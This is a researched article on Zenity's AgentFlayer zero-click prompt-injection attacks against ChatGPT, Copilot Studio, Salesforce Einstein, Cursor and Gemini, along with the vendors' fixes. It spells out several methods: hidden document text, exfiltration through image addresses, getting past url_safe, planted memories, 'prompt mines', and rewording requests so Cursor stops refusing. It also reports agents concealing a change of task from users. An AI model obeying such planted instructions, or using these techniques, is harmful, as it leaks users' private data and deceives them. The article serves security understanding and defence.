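# Tamir Ishay Sharbat's AgentFlayer research on zero-click prompt injection against AI agents

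## What is AgentFlayer, and who did the work?

AgentFlayer is a set of attacks on AI assistants and agents that the security company Zenity made public in August 2025. Michael Bargury, Zenity's co-founder and chief technology officer, and Tamir Ishay Sharbat, a researcher at Zenity Labs, the company's research arm, presented them on 6 August at Black Hat USA, a security conference in Las Vegas. Their session was titled "AI Enterprise Compromise: 0Click Exploit Methods". In its press release, Zenity (2025) named six targets: OpenAI's ChatGPT; Google Gemini; Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software; Microsoft Copilot Studio, which companies use to build their own agents; Salesforce Einstein, the assistant in Salesforce's customer database; and Cursor, an AI code editor, combined with the ticket tracker Jira.

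The researchers wrote instructions in ordinary language and put them in material that the product would process, such as a document, an email, a web form or a support ticket. The language model inside the product then followed those instructions instead of its user's. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, and it required no stolen password or malicious software. In Zenity's demonstrations, the researchers used it to copy keys out of a Google Drive account, extract a customer database, and redirect a company's correspondence with its customers.

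### Sharbat and his colleagues

Sharbat is a software engineer and security researcher, and a core member of the Agentic Security Initiative at OWASP, a non-profit organisation best known for its ranked lists of software security risks. He had worked on the subject with Bargury before. Zenity presented six demonstrations against Microsoft Copilot at Black Hat in 2024, and Bargury credits three of them to Sharbat in Zenity Labs' *Links and materials for Living off Microsoft Copilot*.

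Zenity published the 2025 attacks in a series of blog posts and a talk, and the bylines are a better guide to who did what than most of the press coverage. Sharbat opened the series on 5 June with *AI Agents & 0-Click Exploits*, where he promised to show "why no AI agent is truly secure". The Zenity Labs archive credits him with the next two posts, both on Copilot Studio, one on 11 June about how an attacker finds such agents and one on 7 July about stealing their data. He also wrote *AgentFlayer: ChatGPT Connectors 0click Attack*, published on the day of the talk, and "Prompt Mines", the 14 August post on Salesforce Einstein. Marina Simakov wrote the 1 August post on Cursor and Jira, and Dmitry Lozovoy wrote a second post on ChatGPT, published on 8 August.

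Sharbat wrote four of the six posts on particular attacks, but news reports often named Bargury, the better-known speaker. O'Reilly's round-up of the conference credited the work to Bargury. The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits* (2025) described the Einstein attack as Bargury's demonstration, directly above a social media post in which Bargury tagged Sharbat and another colleague, Ofri Nachfolger. SC Media's *Sloppy AI defenses take cybersecurity back to the 1990s, researchers say* (2025) was more careful, reporting that Sharbat presented the Copilot Studio attack and that Simakov was behind the one on Cursor. A byline doesn't show who first found a flaw, and there are signs of a wider team. Inbar Raz, Zenity's vice president of research, was scheduled to give a talk, *0click Enterprise compromise* (2025), at the hacker camp WHY2025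 three days after Black Hat. Its abstract is nearly word for word the same as that of the Las Vegas talk.

The name "AgentFlayer" has also caused some confusion. Zenity uses it for the whole set, but Hackread's *AgentFlayer 0-click exploit abuses ChatGPT Connectors to Steal 3rd-party app data* uses it for the ChatGPT flaw alone. Zenity seems to have settled on the name late, since an early copy of Simakov's author page at Zenity Labs lists the Jira post without it.

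### Indirect prompt injection

A language model takes in text and produces a continuation. An AI agent is a language model that can call tools, such as search, email or database updates, to carry out a task. The software around the model gives it a text containing the developer's instructions, a list of the tools and the user's request. If the model's output includes a tool call, the software runs the tool, adds the result to the text and passes the longer text back to the model, which produces the next step. Bargury, in Zenity Labs' *Copilot Vulnerable to RCE* (2024), compares the outcome to a small program that the system composes for one request and then throws away. Unlike the developers of an ordinary program, who write out in advance everything it can do, an agent's developers provide the parts, and the text determines how they go together.

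So it matters who can add to the text. The developer's rules, the user's question and the contents of a stranger's email all reach the model in one sequence of tokens, the word fragments it processes. Developers can mark which part came from whom and train the model to give some parts priority. The model will then tend to follow those priorities, but it isn't guaranteed to. The software developer Simon Willison writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that models cannot "reliably distinguish the importance of instructions based on where they came from".

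Willison coined the term "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, an attack in which a visitor types a database command into a web form and a vulnerable program runs it. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's input to the database separately, but a language model has no separate channel for input. Prompt injection is direct when the attacker types to the model, and indirect when the attacker plants text in something the model will read during a task. The victim of an indirect injection is usually the user, who may never see the planted text.

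Suppose a travel agency gives its staff an agent that can read the shared inbox, search the agency's files and send email. An outsider sends what looks like a booking enquiry, but below it is a passage telling the model to find customers' passport details and send them to a given address. The next morning, a clerk asks the agent to summarise new enquiries. The agent reads the inbox, which adds the outsider's passage to the text the model is working from. The model treats the passage as part of its task and searches the files, which adds the passport details to the same text. It then uses the email tool to send the details to the address in the passage. The clerk gets a summary of enquiries and sees nothing odd.

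No tool malfunctioned in this story. The clerk was allowed to search the files and send email, and the agent acted with the clerk's permissions, so a check on access rights would have found nothing wrong.

The theft was possible because the agent had what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three is open to this kind of theft, and removing any one of them prevents it. But removing one can be hard, since a single email tool can hold private messages, receive messages from strangers and send replies.

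The trifecta describes data theft, but an attacker may have another goal. In his slides for *Living off Microsoft Copilot* (2024), Bargury listed three things an attacker needs: a way in, control of the instructions, and either a way out or "a way to cause impact". The last option matters for AgentFlayer because, in the attack on Salesforce Einstein, the agent did harm by overwriting contact records before any data had left the company.

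### What "zero-click" means here

Strictly, a zero-click attack needs no interaction from the victim. With AI assistants, the term is often used more loosely to include attacks that need only ordinary use of the product. Zenity's press release called all of AgentFlayer "0click" and said that the attacks required no user action. Bargury's written summary of the talk, *Pwn the Enterprise*, distinguishes one-click attacks, in which the user takes a single ill-advised step such as following a link, from zero-click attacks, in which the user "has nothing tangible they can do to protect themselves". He counts the attacks on ChatGPT, Copilot Studio, Cursor and Einstein as zero-click, and those on Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot as one-click. Zenity's product page, *AgentFlayer*, makes the narrower claim that no user action is needed "in several scenarios".

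An attack can pass Bargury's test even when the victim takes some action, because the test is whether the victim could have known better. If the travel agency's agent answers new mail automatically overnight, the theft happens with nobody at a desk. In the version above, a clerk has to make a routine request. In a third version, the outsider's passage is in an attached file that the clerk chooses to give the agent. All three can pass the test, because handling enquiries is the clerk's job.

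The AgentFlayer attacks varied in how much they needed a user to do. The Copilot Studio agent responded to incoming email with no person involved. The Cursor and Einstein attacks needed an employee to ask about tickets or cases, which employees do routinely. The ChatGPT attack, as Sharbat described it, needed the victim to upload the attacker's document. Calling that attack zero-click is a stretch. The victim clicks on nothing after the upload, but a cautious person could choose not to trust and upload somebody else's file.

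### Earlier attacks, and what AgentFlayer added

Indirect prompt injection was two and a half years old by the time of the talk. Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced it in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) and tried it on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant at the time. They hid instructions from human visitors on a web page, and the assistant followed those instructions when it processed the page. In one test, it then coaxed the user into giving their real name. Bing Chat blocked certain prompts when a user typed them, but not when they were inside a web page.

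The same researchers also built mock assistants with tools for email, an address book and long-term memory. One forwarded the attacker's message to the user's contacts, like a computer worm. Another stored part of the attack in its memory, which let the attacker regain control in a later session. These assistants ran on prepared content and were not connected to real systems, so the tests showed that a model could behave this way, but not whether a commercial product would. Much of AgentFlayer reads like an answer to that question. Zenity's demonstrations against ChatGPT, for instance, included planting false memories that affected later conversations.

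Johann Rehberger, who writes the security blog Embrace The Red, did much to extend the attacks to real products. His post *Microsoft Copilot* describes a chain that began with a malicious email or shared document and ended with the theft of a user's emails and other personal information. He had reported the full chain to Microsoft in February 2024. Sharbat credits him with the method that the ChatGPT attack uses to smuggle data out through an image.

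Zenity's 2024 work was on the same Microsoft product. Bargury and his colleagues showed that an outsider could take control of a user's Copilot with one email, Teams message or calendar invitation, even if the user never opened it. The attacker had to guess roughly what the user would ask, but "summarize my email" was a safe guess because Microsoft offered it as a ready-made prompt. In one of Sharbat's demonstrations, Copilot gave altered bank details while citing the genuine file as its source. The team counted ten security mechanisms in Copilot, none of which stopped the attack.

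On 11 June 2025, eight weeks before Black Hat, Aim Labs disclosed EchoLeak. Aim Labs was the research group of Aim Security, another company that sells protection for AI systems. It had told Microsoft about the flaw in January, and Microsoft completed the patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). The attack again started with one email to a Copilot user. In *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Ravia (2025) argues that EchoLeak was new because earlier attacks either required the user to point the assistant at the malicious material or let the attacker extract only a narrow kind of data. With EchoLeak, the user only had to keep asking Copilot about work, and anything in Copilot's current context could leak. Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected.

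Willison, in a post on *Breaking down 'EchoLeak'* (2025), classed EchoLeak as an extended variant of attacks already familiar from a dozen products. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, treat it as the first known case of prompt injection being turned into a working attack for data theft. Willison is looking at the mechanism, which was old, while the case for a "first" rests on how little the victim had to do and how many defences the attack got past.

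Aim Labs responded to AgentFlayer in much the same way. Its head, Itay Ravia, told Hackread that "the AgentFlayer zero-click attack is a subset of the same EchoLeak primitives", meaning the basic building blocks of an attack. Ravia had his own discovery to defend, but he has a good case about the ChatGPT attack, which was the subject of Hackread's article. Both attacks use planted text to get at private data and an image to send it out. By the standard he had set in June, Sharbat's version is the weaker of the two, because the user has to hand over the poisoned file.

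The remark fits the rest of the set less well. The Copilot Studio agent sent the data out with its own email tool, so the attacker didn't need an image. Einstein changed records, which EchoLeak did not do. Sharbat had drawn this distinction in his June post. He wrote that almost all attacks on assistants that mostly read and answer had been one-click, whereas an attacker who hijacks an agent with tools can use those tools without any action by the user.

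Bargury presented the talk as the first full zero-click compromise of ChatGPT, Copilot Studio, Cursor and Einstein, but said that the attacks on Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot were from the year before and still worked. His claim to be first depends on his definition of zero-click. For ChatGPT it also depends on the word "full", since Willison's list of data-theft attacks on ChatGPT goes back to April 2023. In a post on *When a Jira Ticket Can Steal Your Secrets* (2025), Willison called the Cursor attack a classic case of the trifecta and saw nothing new in its mechanism.

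Zenity showed for the first time how widespread the problem was. In a single project, it used one general method to compromise products from five companies. In several of them, the attacker could get in through a channel that businesses deliberately keep open to the public, such as a support mailbox or a website contact form, which a company can't close without turning customers away.

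## How did one document make ChatGPT leak files from Google Drive?

In 2025 OpenAI added connectors to ChatGPT, which let it search and read a user's accounts on other services, such as Google Drive, SharePoint and GitHub. An employee who has connected the company's file store can ask about holiday rules and get an answer based on the staff manual. Connectors give ChatGPT two parts of Willison's trifecta, access to private files and access to documents written by strangers. Sharbat used the way ChatGPT displays images for the third part, a way to send the data out.

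### The attack, step by step

The attack starts with an ordinary-looking document. In his post for Zenity Labs, Sharbat describes adding a passage to it in tiny white type that a person won't see. ChatGPT works from the text in the file, whatever its colour or size. When the victim uploads the document and asks for a summary, ChatGPT receives the hidden passage with the rest of the text.

In the passage, Sharbat told the model to cancel the summary and search the connected Google Drive for API keys. An API key is a string of characters that a program sends to an online service to identify the account it is acting for, and a thief can often use it as the owner would. Sharbat also told the model to answer with an image whose web address contained the keys, and not to mention the change of task. He wrapped these instructions in a cover story because ChatGPT tends to avoid looking for sensitive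 information.

The keys reached the attacker through the web address of an image. ChatGPT formats its answers with simple text marks, one of which stands for an image at a given web address. When an answer contains that mark, the user's browser immediately requests the image from the server at that address. A web address can include extra information, such as the words somebody typed into a search box, and servers commonly log the full addresses that browsers request. If the model writes the keys into the address of an image on the attacker's server, the browser sends them to the attacker's log when it requests the image. In the video that Bargury published with *Pwn the Enterprise*, the image was a transparent pixel, so the victim couldn't see it.

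Sharbat took the method from Rehberger, who had reported it to OpenAI in April 2023 and also to Microsoft, whose Bing Chat had the same flaw. Microsoft generally stopped Bing Chat from loading such images the following month, but Rehberger recalls in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* that OpenAI showed little interest in fixing the problem. OpenAI introduced its first defence in December 2023. Before displaying an image, ChatGPT sent its address to an OpenAI service called "url_safe" and loaded the image only if the service approved it. According to the timeline in Rehberger's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, the check at first covered only the web version of ChatGPT and left the iPhone app exposed.

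This check blocked Sharbat's first attempt. He uploaded the document and asked for a summary, but no image appeared because url_safe had rejected his server's address. He then tried an address on a service that the check allowed, and the attack leaked the keys.

A list of trusted sites is a weak test of where data goes because a site's name shows who runs it, but someone else may be reading the data. Large hosting companies rent space to almost anyone, and a customer may be able to see requests for their own files. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) advises against relying on such lists because many reputable sites forward visitors to other addresses. It adds that a very strict list produces so many warnings that people learn to click through them.

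Outsiders didn't know exactly what url_safe checked. Less than three weeks before the talk, Bargury wrote on his blog that it made sure the user had provided an image's address and ChatGPT hadn't generated it during the conversation. He added, "Until someone finds a bypass." If the check had fully enforced this rule, it would have stopped Sharbat's second attempt too, because the model had to build the address after finding the keys.

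### Uploaded by the victim, or shared by the attacker

The victim has to upload the file, but Sharbat argues that this is a modest requirement because people often give ChatGPT documents from elsewhere to avoid reading them. He also describes a malicious employee who adds hidden text to every document they can access, or sends colleagues long, respectable-looking files that those colleagues are likely to want summarised.

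Press reports of the Black Hat demonstration describe a different start to the attack. In The Decoder's *An invisible prompt in a Google Doc made ChatGPT access data*, the attacker shares the document with the victim, which places it in the victim's Google Drive. When the victim later asks ChatGPT to summarise a recent meeting, ChatGPT finds the planted document and looks for API keys instead. SecurityWeek also reported that the attack involved sharing a file. This version fits Bargury's statement that the attacker needs to know only the victim's email address, which would not be enough if the victim had to upload the file.

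Sharing the document makes the attack much more dangerous because the victim never has to decide whether to trust it and may not know it exists. The victim still has to ask ChatGPT a question that leads it to the planted document, so The Decoder's description of a leak "without any user interaction" is slightly overstated.

In both versions, the theft was a staged demonstration that could extract only a little data at a time. The Decoder reported that the method could not transfer whole documents. Web addresses have practical length limits, so an image request can carry a password or a few lines of text but not a long contract. A small leak can still be serious, because an API key is usually well under a few hundred characters long and may give access to a system that holds far more than the Drive does.

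Sharbat points out that an attacker could write the same kind of instruction for any other service the user had connected, including OneDrive and GitHub.

### Planted memories

Zenity's work on ChatGPT went beyond stealing keys. Lozovoy's post for Zenity Labs, *Minimum Clicks, Maximum Leaks*, surveys zero-click and one-click attacks carried out with language alone. The talk included two demonstrations of an attack on ChatGPT's memory, the notes it keeps about a user from one conversation to the next. In the first, a planted memory caused ChatGPT to recommend a malicious software library when the victim asked for code. In the second, ChatGPT persuaded the victim to do something foolish.

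A planted memory carries over into later chats. *HackedGPT*, a study by another security company, Tenable, explains that ChatGPT's software adds the user's memories to the system prompt, the block of standing instructions that the model receives at the start of a conversation. An attacker who gets a sentence into memory therefore no longer needs the document, and the victim has little reason to connect a bad recommendation with a file from weeks before.

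Rehberger had found this weakness too. In *ChatGPT: Hacking Memories with Prompt Injection*, he showed that a Google Doc mentioned in a conversation could write to ChatGPT's memory. When he reported false memories to OpenAI in May 2024, the company closed the ticket, calling it a model safety issue rather than a security issue. The next month he sent a complete attack in which a planted memory made ChatGPT keep sending data to the attacker across separate chats. OpenAI fixed that flaw in September 2024.

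GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, sometimes refused malicious instructions. Bargury published an example from July 2025 in which it refused to store a malicious memory that he had placed in a Google Drive document. The successful demonstrations the next month show that an attacker could still get a memory stored with different wording or by another route. These examples don't show how often an ordinary attempt would have worked.

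### OpenAI's fixes and the attacks that followed

The Decoder reported that Zenity told OpenAI about the ChatGPT attack before the talk and that OpenAI quickly blocked it. Bargury listed the flaw as fixed, with a reward of $1,111. He used "fixed" to mean only that Zenity's injection no longer worked. Rehberger adds that OpenAI strengthened url_safe around August 2025, which addressed the attacks shown at Black Hat and others he was publishing that month. The model could still treat a stranger's text as instructions, but this method of leaking data had become harder to use.

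Other researchers soon found ways around the changes. In September 2025 the security company Radware disclosed ShadowLeak, an attack on Deep Research, the ChatGPT agent that searches many sources and writes a report. Deep Research could open web pages by itself, so the attacker didn't need an image. The attack made the agent add private data to a web address and open it. OpenAI responded by restricting ChatGPT to opening web addresses exactly as they were given to it.

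Radware's next attack, described in *ZombieAgent*, worked within that rule. It starts with an email that contains a set of ready-made links, one for each letter and digit. When the user later asks ChatGPT to do something with their Gmail account, ChatGPT reads the inbox, and the planted instructions make it spell out private information by opening one link after another. ChatGPT never changes an address, but the order of the visits gives the attacker the text. The requests come from OpenAI's servers rather than the victim's browser, so the victim's employer could not catch them by watching its own network. Radware also tested a version using images, but found it less reliable and easier to block.

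ZombieAgent could also persist and spread. OpenAI had tried to keep connectors and memory apart by blocking ChatGPT from using memory in a chat where it had already used a connector, but Radware found that it could still use memory first and then a connector. A file that the user shared with ChatGPT could store a rule in its memory that made it check the attacker's email for new instructions before answering each message. In another test, the researchers altered a user's stored medical history, which led ChatGPT to give harmful advice. They also had ChatGPT collect addresses from the user's inbox so that the attacker's server could send the same email to each one.

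Radware reported this on 26 September 2025 through Bugcrowd, a company that handles such reports for OpenAI. Bugcrowd reproduced the attack within four days, but OpenAI didn't fix it until 16 December. According to the news report *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*, OpenAI restricted the links ChatGPT would open from emails, mainly to those in a well-known public index of the web.

Tenable had published seven ChatGPT flaws in November 2025. One of its attacks got past url_safe with links that appeared to belong to Microsoft's Bing, again using a separate link for each character. Tenable worked mostly on GPT-4 but confirmed that some of the methods also worked on GPT-5. *Researchers trick ChatGPT into prompt injecting itself* reported that OpenAI had fixed some of the flaws but that other techniques still worked.

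In January 2026 OpenAI explained that ChatGPT now checks whether the exact web address was already public before the conversation, instead of whether the site is reputable. OpenAI runs a crawler, a program that records public web addresses much as a search engine does, with no access to users' chats or accounts. ChatGPT can automatically open any address the crawler has recorded. For other addresses, it looks for another source or warns the user that the link may contain information from the conversation.

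This is a much better test than a list of trusted sites, because an address that contains a freshly stolen API key is almost certain to be new, whatever site it belongs to. The check would therefore catch the address Sharbat used. OpenAI says the check is meant only to stop data from leaking quietly through the address itself, and that it doesn't make a web page's contents trustworthy or stop the page from carrying malicious instructions.

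Rehberger called the change "a significant improvement" but not a complete solution. The letter-by-letter method can still work if the attacker's links are already in the index, and anyone with a fair-sized website probably has enough indexed pages to assign one to each letter and digit. With those 36 pages, each visit reveals one character, so leaking a 40-character key takes 40 visits, compared with one in Sharbat's attack. Rehberger suggests stopping ChatGPT from opening the same address twice in a session, which would make it hard to leak anything with a repeated character. He had not tested whether OpenAI already did this.

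He also worries that OpenAI's engineers might forget to apply the check in a new feature. This is a reasonable concern, because the original url_safe was missing from the Mac and iPhone apps.

Later research found ways to leak data that the check was not designed to stop. In March 2026, Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* described a hidden internet connection from the isolated environment where ChatGPT runs code. A single malicious prompt could use it to leak a user's messages and uploaded files. In July, Zenity's *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* described a flaw in ChatGPT's tool for building agents. If an employee clicked a phishing link, that one click could create an agent under the attacker's control, with access to the email, calendar and cloud storage the employee had already connected. The attacker therefore didn't have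 to send data out in an image address. OpenAI has since fixed this flaw.

The image method has also appeared in attacks on newer products from other companies. Willison (2026) describes an attack on Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent that could send email to its user's own inbox without asking for approval. The inbox displayed images from the web, and loading the images in these emails could send the user's data to an attacker.

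## How were agents from Microsoft, Salesforce and Cursor hijacked, and what did the vendors do?

The agents from Microsoft, Salesforce and Cursor had tools that could send an email, change a record or contact a website, while ChatGPT's Google Drive connector could only search and read.

### Microsoft Copilot Studio

In late October 2024, Microsoft released a video about a customer service agent that the consulting firm McKinsey had built with Copilot Studio. The agent monitored an inbox for customer requests. For each new email, it looked up the customer's earlier dealings with the firm, chose a suitable consultant and emailed that person the details. No employee had to start it or approve its messages.

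Zenity attacked a simplified copy of McKinsey's agent that its team had built, not the agent itself. Zenity Labs describes the copy as having the same mechanics. Any email to the copy's inbox started it. It had a file listing which employee looked after which customer, a tool for looking up Salesforce records and a tool for sending email. Mitchell (2025), in *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records*, reports that Zenity connected the copy to a Salesforce sandbox, a separate test environment, so the demonstration leaked no real customer records.

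The published attack consists of four emails. The first told the agent to reply with the names of its data sources, and the second told it to list its tools. The agent obeyed both, and its list included an internal search tool that Copilot Studio normally uses behind the scenes. These replies let Sharbat tell the agent exactly what to fetch. The third email asked for the contents of the file, and the agent sent back every row, roughly ten in all. The fourth made the agent look up customer records in Salesforce and email them to the attacker. According to Zenity Labs, it sent dozens of full records, as many as fitted into one message.

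According to SC Media, Sharbat told the Black Hat audience that agents often have filters on their input and output, but "there's no filter between the LLM and its tools". Zenity's copy of the agent sent the records with its email tool, so a filter that checked only its ordinary answers could have missed them.

The agent that leaked was a copy of a customer support agent Microsoft had showcased, and it leaked dozens of records from a test system. One email was enough to steal customer records. Zenity's press release (2025) made the result sound bigger by saying that the agent "showcased by Microsoft on stage" had leaked "entire CRM databases". A CRM, or customer relationship management system, stores a company's records of its customers and its dealings with them. An attacker could send more emails, and Sharbat estimates that the agent could leak about 100 rows of a file at a time, but he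 doesn't show anyone emptying a large database this way.

Sharbat advises companies to let only chosen addresses start an agent. That would work for an agent that serves staff or existing clients, but not for one that takes enquiries from new customers.

### What the count of exposed agents measured

Zenity also announced finding over 3,000 Copilot Studio agents on the internet that "can reveal their internal tools". Bargury put the number above 3,500 in *Pwn the Enterprise*. Mitchell went further and described 3,500 agents as "wide open to similar prompt injections".

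The press release's figure of about 3,000 agents came from a scanner. According to Zenity Labs' *Agentic Recon*, outsiders can often look up or guess the parts of a Copilot Studio agent's web address. The scanner tries many combinations, and Microsoft's server responds differently depending on whether an agent doesn't exist, requires a login or is open to anyone. Zenity found tens of thousands of agents this way. The 3,000 or so appear to be those that a stranger could use without logging in.

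The count is therefore a poor measure of how many companies could lose their customer records. It doesn't separate out the agents that could read a customer database or send email, and it might omit agents like McKinsey's, which customers reach through an inbox. Some agents are public on purpose, and Zenity Labs acknowledges that finding one doesn't necessarily mean it's vulnerable. But some exposed things they shouldn't have, including a confidential document from a Fortune 500 company.

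Copilot Studio agents used to be public by default. Microsoft changed this after a Zenity talk in 2024, and new agents now require a login unless their builder decides otherwise. But Microsoft (2026) wrote in February that it still repeatedly saw agents that companies had shared too widely or left open without a login. It published searches that customers could run in its Defender security software to find these agents.

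### Microsoft's fix

Zenity reported the email attack to Microsoft on 21 February 2025. Microsoft confirmed the behaviour on 13 March and issued a fix on 24 April. It rated the flaw critical, its highest severity rating, and paid Zenity $8,000. By the time Sharbat published his account, his attack emails no longer worked.

Microsoft didn't tell Zenity how the fix worked, but Zenity's tests suggested it was mainly a prompt-injection classifier, a filter meant to catch malicious instructions before the model reads them. If so, the agent kept the same tools and open inbox, and an attacker could still exploit them with new wording that got past the filter. Sharbat expected attackers to find such wording.

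Office 365 IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) is a useful outside view because its author distrusts security companies' reports, which he thinks are often hyped. He took this one seriously because Microsoft had. He also doubts that a company could spot one email full of stolen customer records among the mass of ordinary activity in its logs. He recommends limiting who can build agents and reviewing each agent before publication.

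In September 2025, Zenity announced that its product could now check tool calls inside Copilot Studio agents (Zenity, 2025). Sharbat had pointed out the lack of such checks on stage a month earlier. His description fits the attack well, but Zenity was also selling a product to address the problem.

### Salesforce Einstein

Salesforce had designed Einstein to resist prompt injection. In most agents, the model reads the result of a tool call before choosing the next step. Einstein's model chose the tool, but ordinary code then showed the user the result directly. If an employee asked for open support cases, the model started the search but did not read the results, so an outsider's instructions inside a case would have no effect.

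Zenity Labs' *Prompt Mines* describes this as a deliberate choice to give up some usefulness for security. Bargury cited it on his blog in July 2025 as an example of a hard boundary, a limit that ordinary code enforces regardless of what an attacker persuades the model to do. He added that it would hold until someone found a bypass.

A follow-up question bypassed the protection. Einstein kept earlier results in the conversation so that the model could answer questions about them, so the protection only delayed the model's reading of the outsider's text until the next turn.

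Sharbat calls instructions that exploit this delay "prompt mines", because they wait for a particular question. In his first test, he put a false name for the user in the subject line of a case. When he asked Einstein for open cases and then for the user's name, it gave the false one. Next he planted a false answer to a question about the user's accounts, which Einstein would normally look up in the database. It gave the planted answer without searching. An employee had little chance of seeing the planted case, because Einstein displayed only the first three records but kept the rest in the conversation.

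The only free text the search returned was each case's subject line, which Salesforce limits to 255 characters. That was too short for a full attack, so Sharbat split his instructions across four cases, which the model read together. The instructions told it to respond to a question about the first case by looking up the customer contacts and changing their details one after another. Once an employee asked that question, there was no way to stop the changes.

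In the version The Decoder reported from Black Hat, Einstein replaced every customer's email address with one at a domain the attacker controlled. Each new address encoded the original, so the attacker knew who each message was meant for. The attacker could read the company's mail to its customers and then forward it to them, and the company and its customers might not notice.

The attack depended on several conditions:

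- **A public way to create cases.** Many companies automatically turn emails to a support address into cases, or put a form on their website. Bargury reports finding hundreds of such forms through Google searches.
- **A tool that could change records.** Einstein had none by default, but an administrator could add a ready-made one with two clicks.
- **The right questions.** An employee had to ask for open cases and later ask the question that set off the mine. Sharbat found that this could work even five turns later.

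Zenity's count of forms covers only the first condition, not how many of those companies used Einstein with a tool for changing records.

### Where prompt mines came from

Sharbat credits the idea to Rehberger, who calls his version "delayed tool invocation". Rehberger found it in November 2023 in Google's assistant, then called Bard and now Gemini. According to Embrace The Red's *Google Gemini*, the assistant would not open a user's private files in the same turn that it read an untrusted email. Rehberger wrote an email that told the assistant to wait for the user's next request. On the next turn, the assistant opened a document in his Google Drive.

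Google's protection let the model read the outsider's text but withheld certain tools. Salesforce withheld the text instead and left the model's tools available. Both protections ended when the user typed another message.

Rehberger later used the method to plant false memories in Gemini. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* records that Google rated the risk as low in both likelihood and impact. Rehberger recommends that the assistant ask the user to confirm every sensitive action once untrusted text has entered a conversation. Under that rule, an employee in the Einstein attack who had asked what a case was about would have seen a request to change a customer's email address, which is odd enough that many people would refuse.

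### Did Salesforce fix the flaw?

Zenity and Salesforce disagree about whether Salesforce had fixed the problem. In a post that the Zenity Labs archive dates 14 August 2025, Sharbat writes that Salesforce's engineers already knew about it and that the company would not give a date for a fix. He adds, "As of today, the attack still works." But in SecurityWeek's *Major Enterprise AI Assistants Can Be Abused for Data Theft, Manipulation*, a Salesforce spokesperson said that the company had "fixed the specific issue on July 11, 2025" and that nobody could exploit it any longer.

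Salesforce and Sharbat almost certainly mean the same flaw, since the spokesperson called it the vulnerability "reported by Zenity". They may disagree about what counts as a fix, as Salesforce could have blocked the version in Zenity's report while a variation still worked. Sharbat could also have written his sentence before 11 July and not tested the attack again before publishing. On 8 August, Bargury still listed the ticket as closed and didn't mention a fix, so Salesforce may never have told Zenity about one.

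In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents and Agentforce to Hijacking Attacks?*, Salesforce made the weaker claim to Morgan that it had added "layered, preventive controls designed to mitigate prompt injection risks". It didn't give a date or say that the attack had stopped working. Salesforce probably did change something in July, but neither side has published a dated test showing whether prompt mines still worked in mid-August.

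Zenity told SecurityWeek that every vendor except the makers of ChatGPT and Copilot Studio had marked its flaws as "won't fix". This was unfair to Salesforce, which had refused to promise a date for a fix but said in a reply published by Bargury that its engineers "are working to fix it".

Attackers could still get into Salesforce's products through public forms. In *ForcedLeak*, Willison describes how another company, Noma Security, attacked Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building agents. Noma planted its instructions through a sales enquiry form and got data out through an image.

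### Cursor and Jira

Cursor can connect to other services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking AI agents to outside tools and data. A developer who connects Jira can ask Cursor to deal with a ticket, which is a record of a bug or task.

Jira can contain text from outsiders, though developers may think of it as an internal system. Many companies use customer support software, such as Zendesk, that automatically copies customers' requests into Jira. An outsider can email the support address, and the text becomes a ticket that a developer later gives to Cursor. Bargury reports finding hundreds of mailboxes that open Jira tickets automatically. As with the Salesforce forms, that count doesn't show who used the vulnerable agent.

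Simakov first tried to steal secrets from a repository, the folder that holds a project's code and its history. Her first ticket asked for API keys, and Cursor refused on security grounds. Her second described what she wanted without calling it a key, and Cursor found and leaked an access token, a string that a program uses to prove its identity. According to Zenity Labs, Cursor can send such a secret out by putting it in a web address and visiting the attacker's site, or by adding it to the Jira ticket as a comment. The comment is especially useful to an attacker if the company's support software copies comments back to the customer.

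This test depended on auto-run mode, in which Cursor calls tools without asking the developer for approval. Simakov says the setting is common because approving every call is exhausting. With auto-run off, a developer could have stopped the theft, but only by reading the requests carefully.

Her second test targeted dummy login details for Amazon's cloud service. Developers often store such credentials on their own computers, outside the repository. Cursor refused several attempts, but then accepted a ticket that disguised the search as troubleshooting and hid the instructions in encoded text. It searched her folders, found the credentials and prepared to send them out. The External-File Protection setting was on, but it didn't stop Cursor from reading files outside the project.

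Simakov first describes this set-up as having auto-run on, but later in her post explains that she had turned it off as a precaution, so the dummy credentials did not leave her computer automatically. She writes that they would have with auto-run on, which is likely because the repository test had already leaked a token in that mode. Bargury merges the two tests in his summary, where he describes Cursor collecting credentials from the developer's machine and sending them to the attacker.

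Zenity told Cursor about the problem on 27 June 2025. Three days later, Cursor replied that this was "a known issue" and that MCP connections to untrusted data were a serious risk. It advised users to review each connection and use only those that access trusted content. It also recommended using a .cursorignore file to list files that the agent should not access.

The advice is sound but hard to follow, because a developer who trusts Jira may not know that another department has connected it to a public mailbox. Cursor recommended the ignore file for secrets in a repository, so it did not clearly address Simakov's second test, and she calls it a best-effort control rather than a guarantee. She advises companies to turn auto-run off by default and, where they allow it, to restrict the commands Cursor can run. Rebecca Lynch, a researcher at Nvidia, demonstrated other attacks on Cursor at the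 same conference. SC Media reports that Cursor responded with optional safeguards and did not fix the problems.

### Gemini, Microsoft 365 Copilot and the vendors' responses

In Zenity's demonstrations, an outsider's message made Google Gemini offer the user a phishing link or give the attacker's bank details instead of a supplier's. Microsoft 365 Copilot also offered a phishing link when the user asked for a summary of their email, much as it had the year before.

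Bargury listed Google's ticket as closed after more than 90 days. Google later told SecurityWeek that it had recently deployed "new, layered defenses that fix this type of issue" and that attackers rarely used prompt injection in practice. In the statement, Google didn't say whether it had tested those defences against Zenity's messages.

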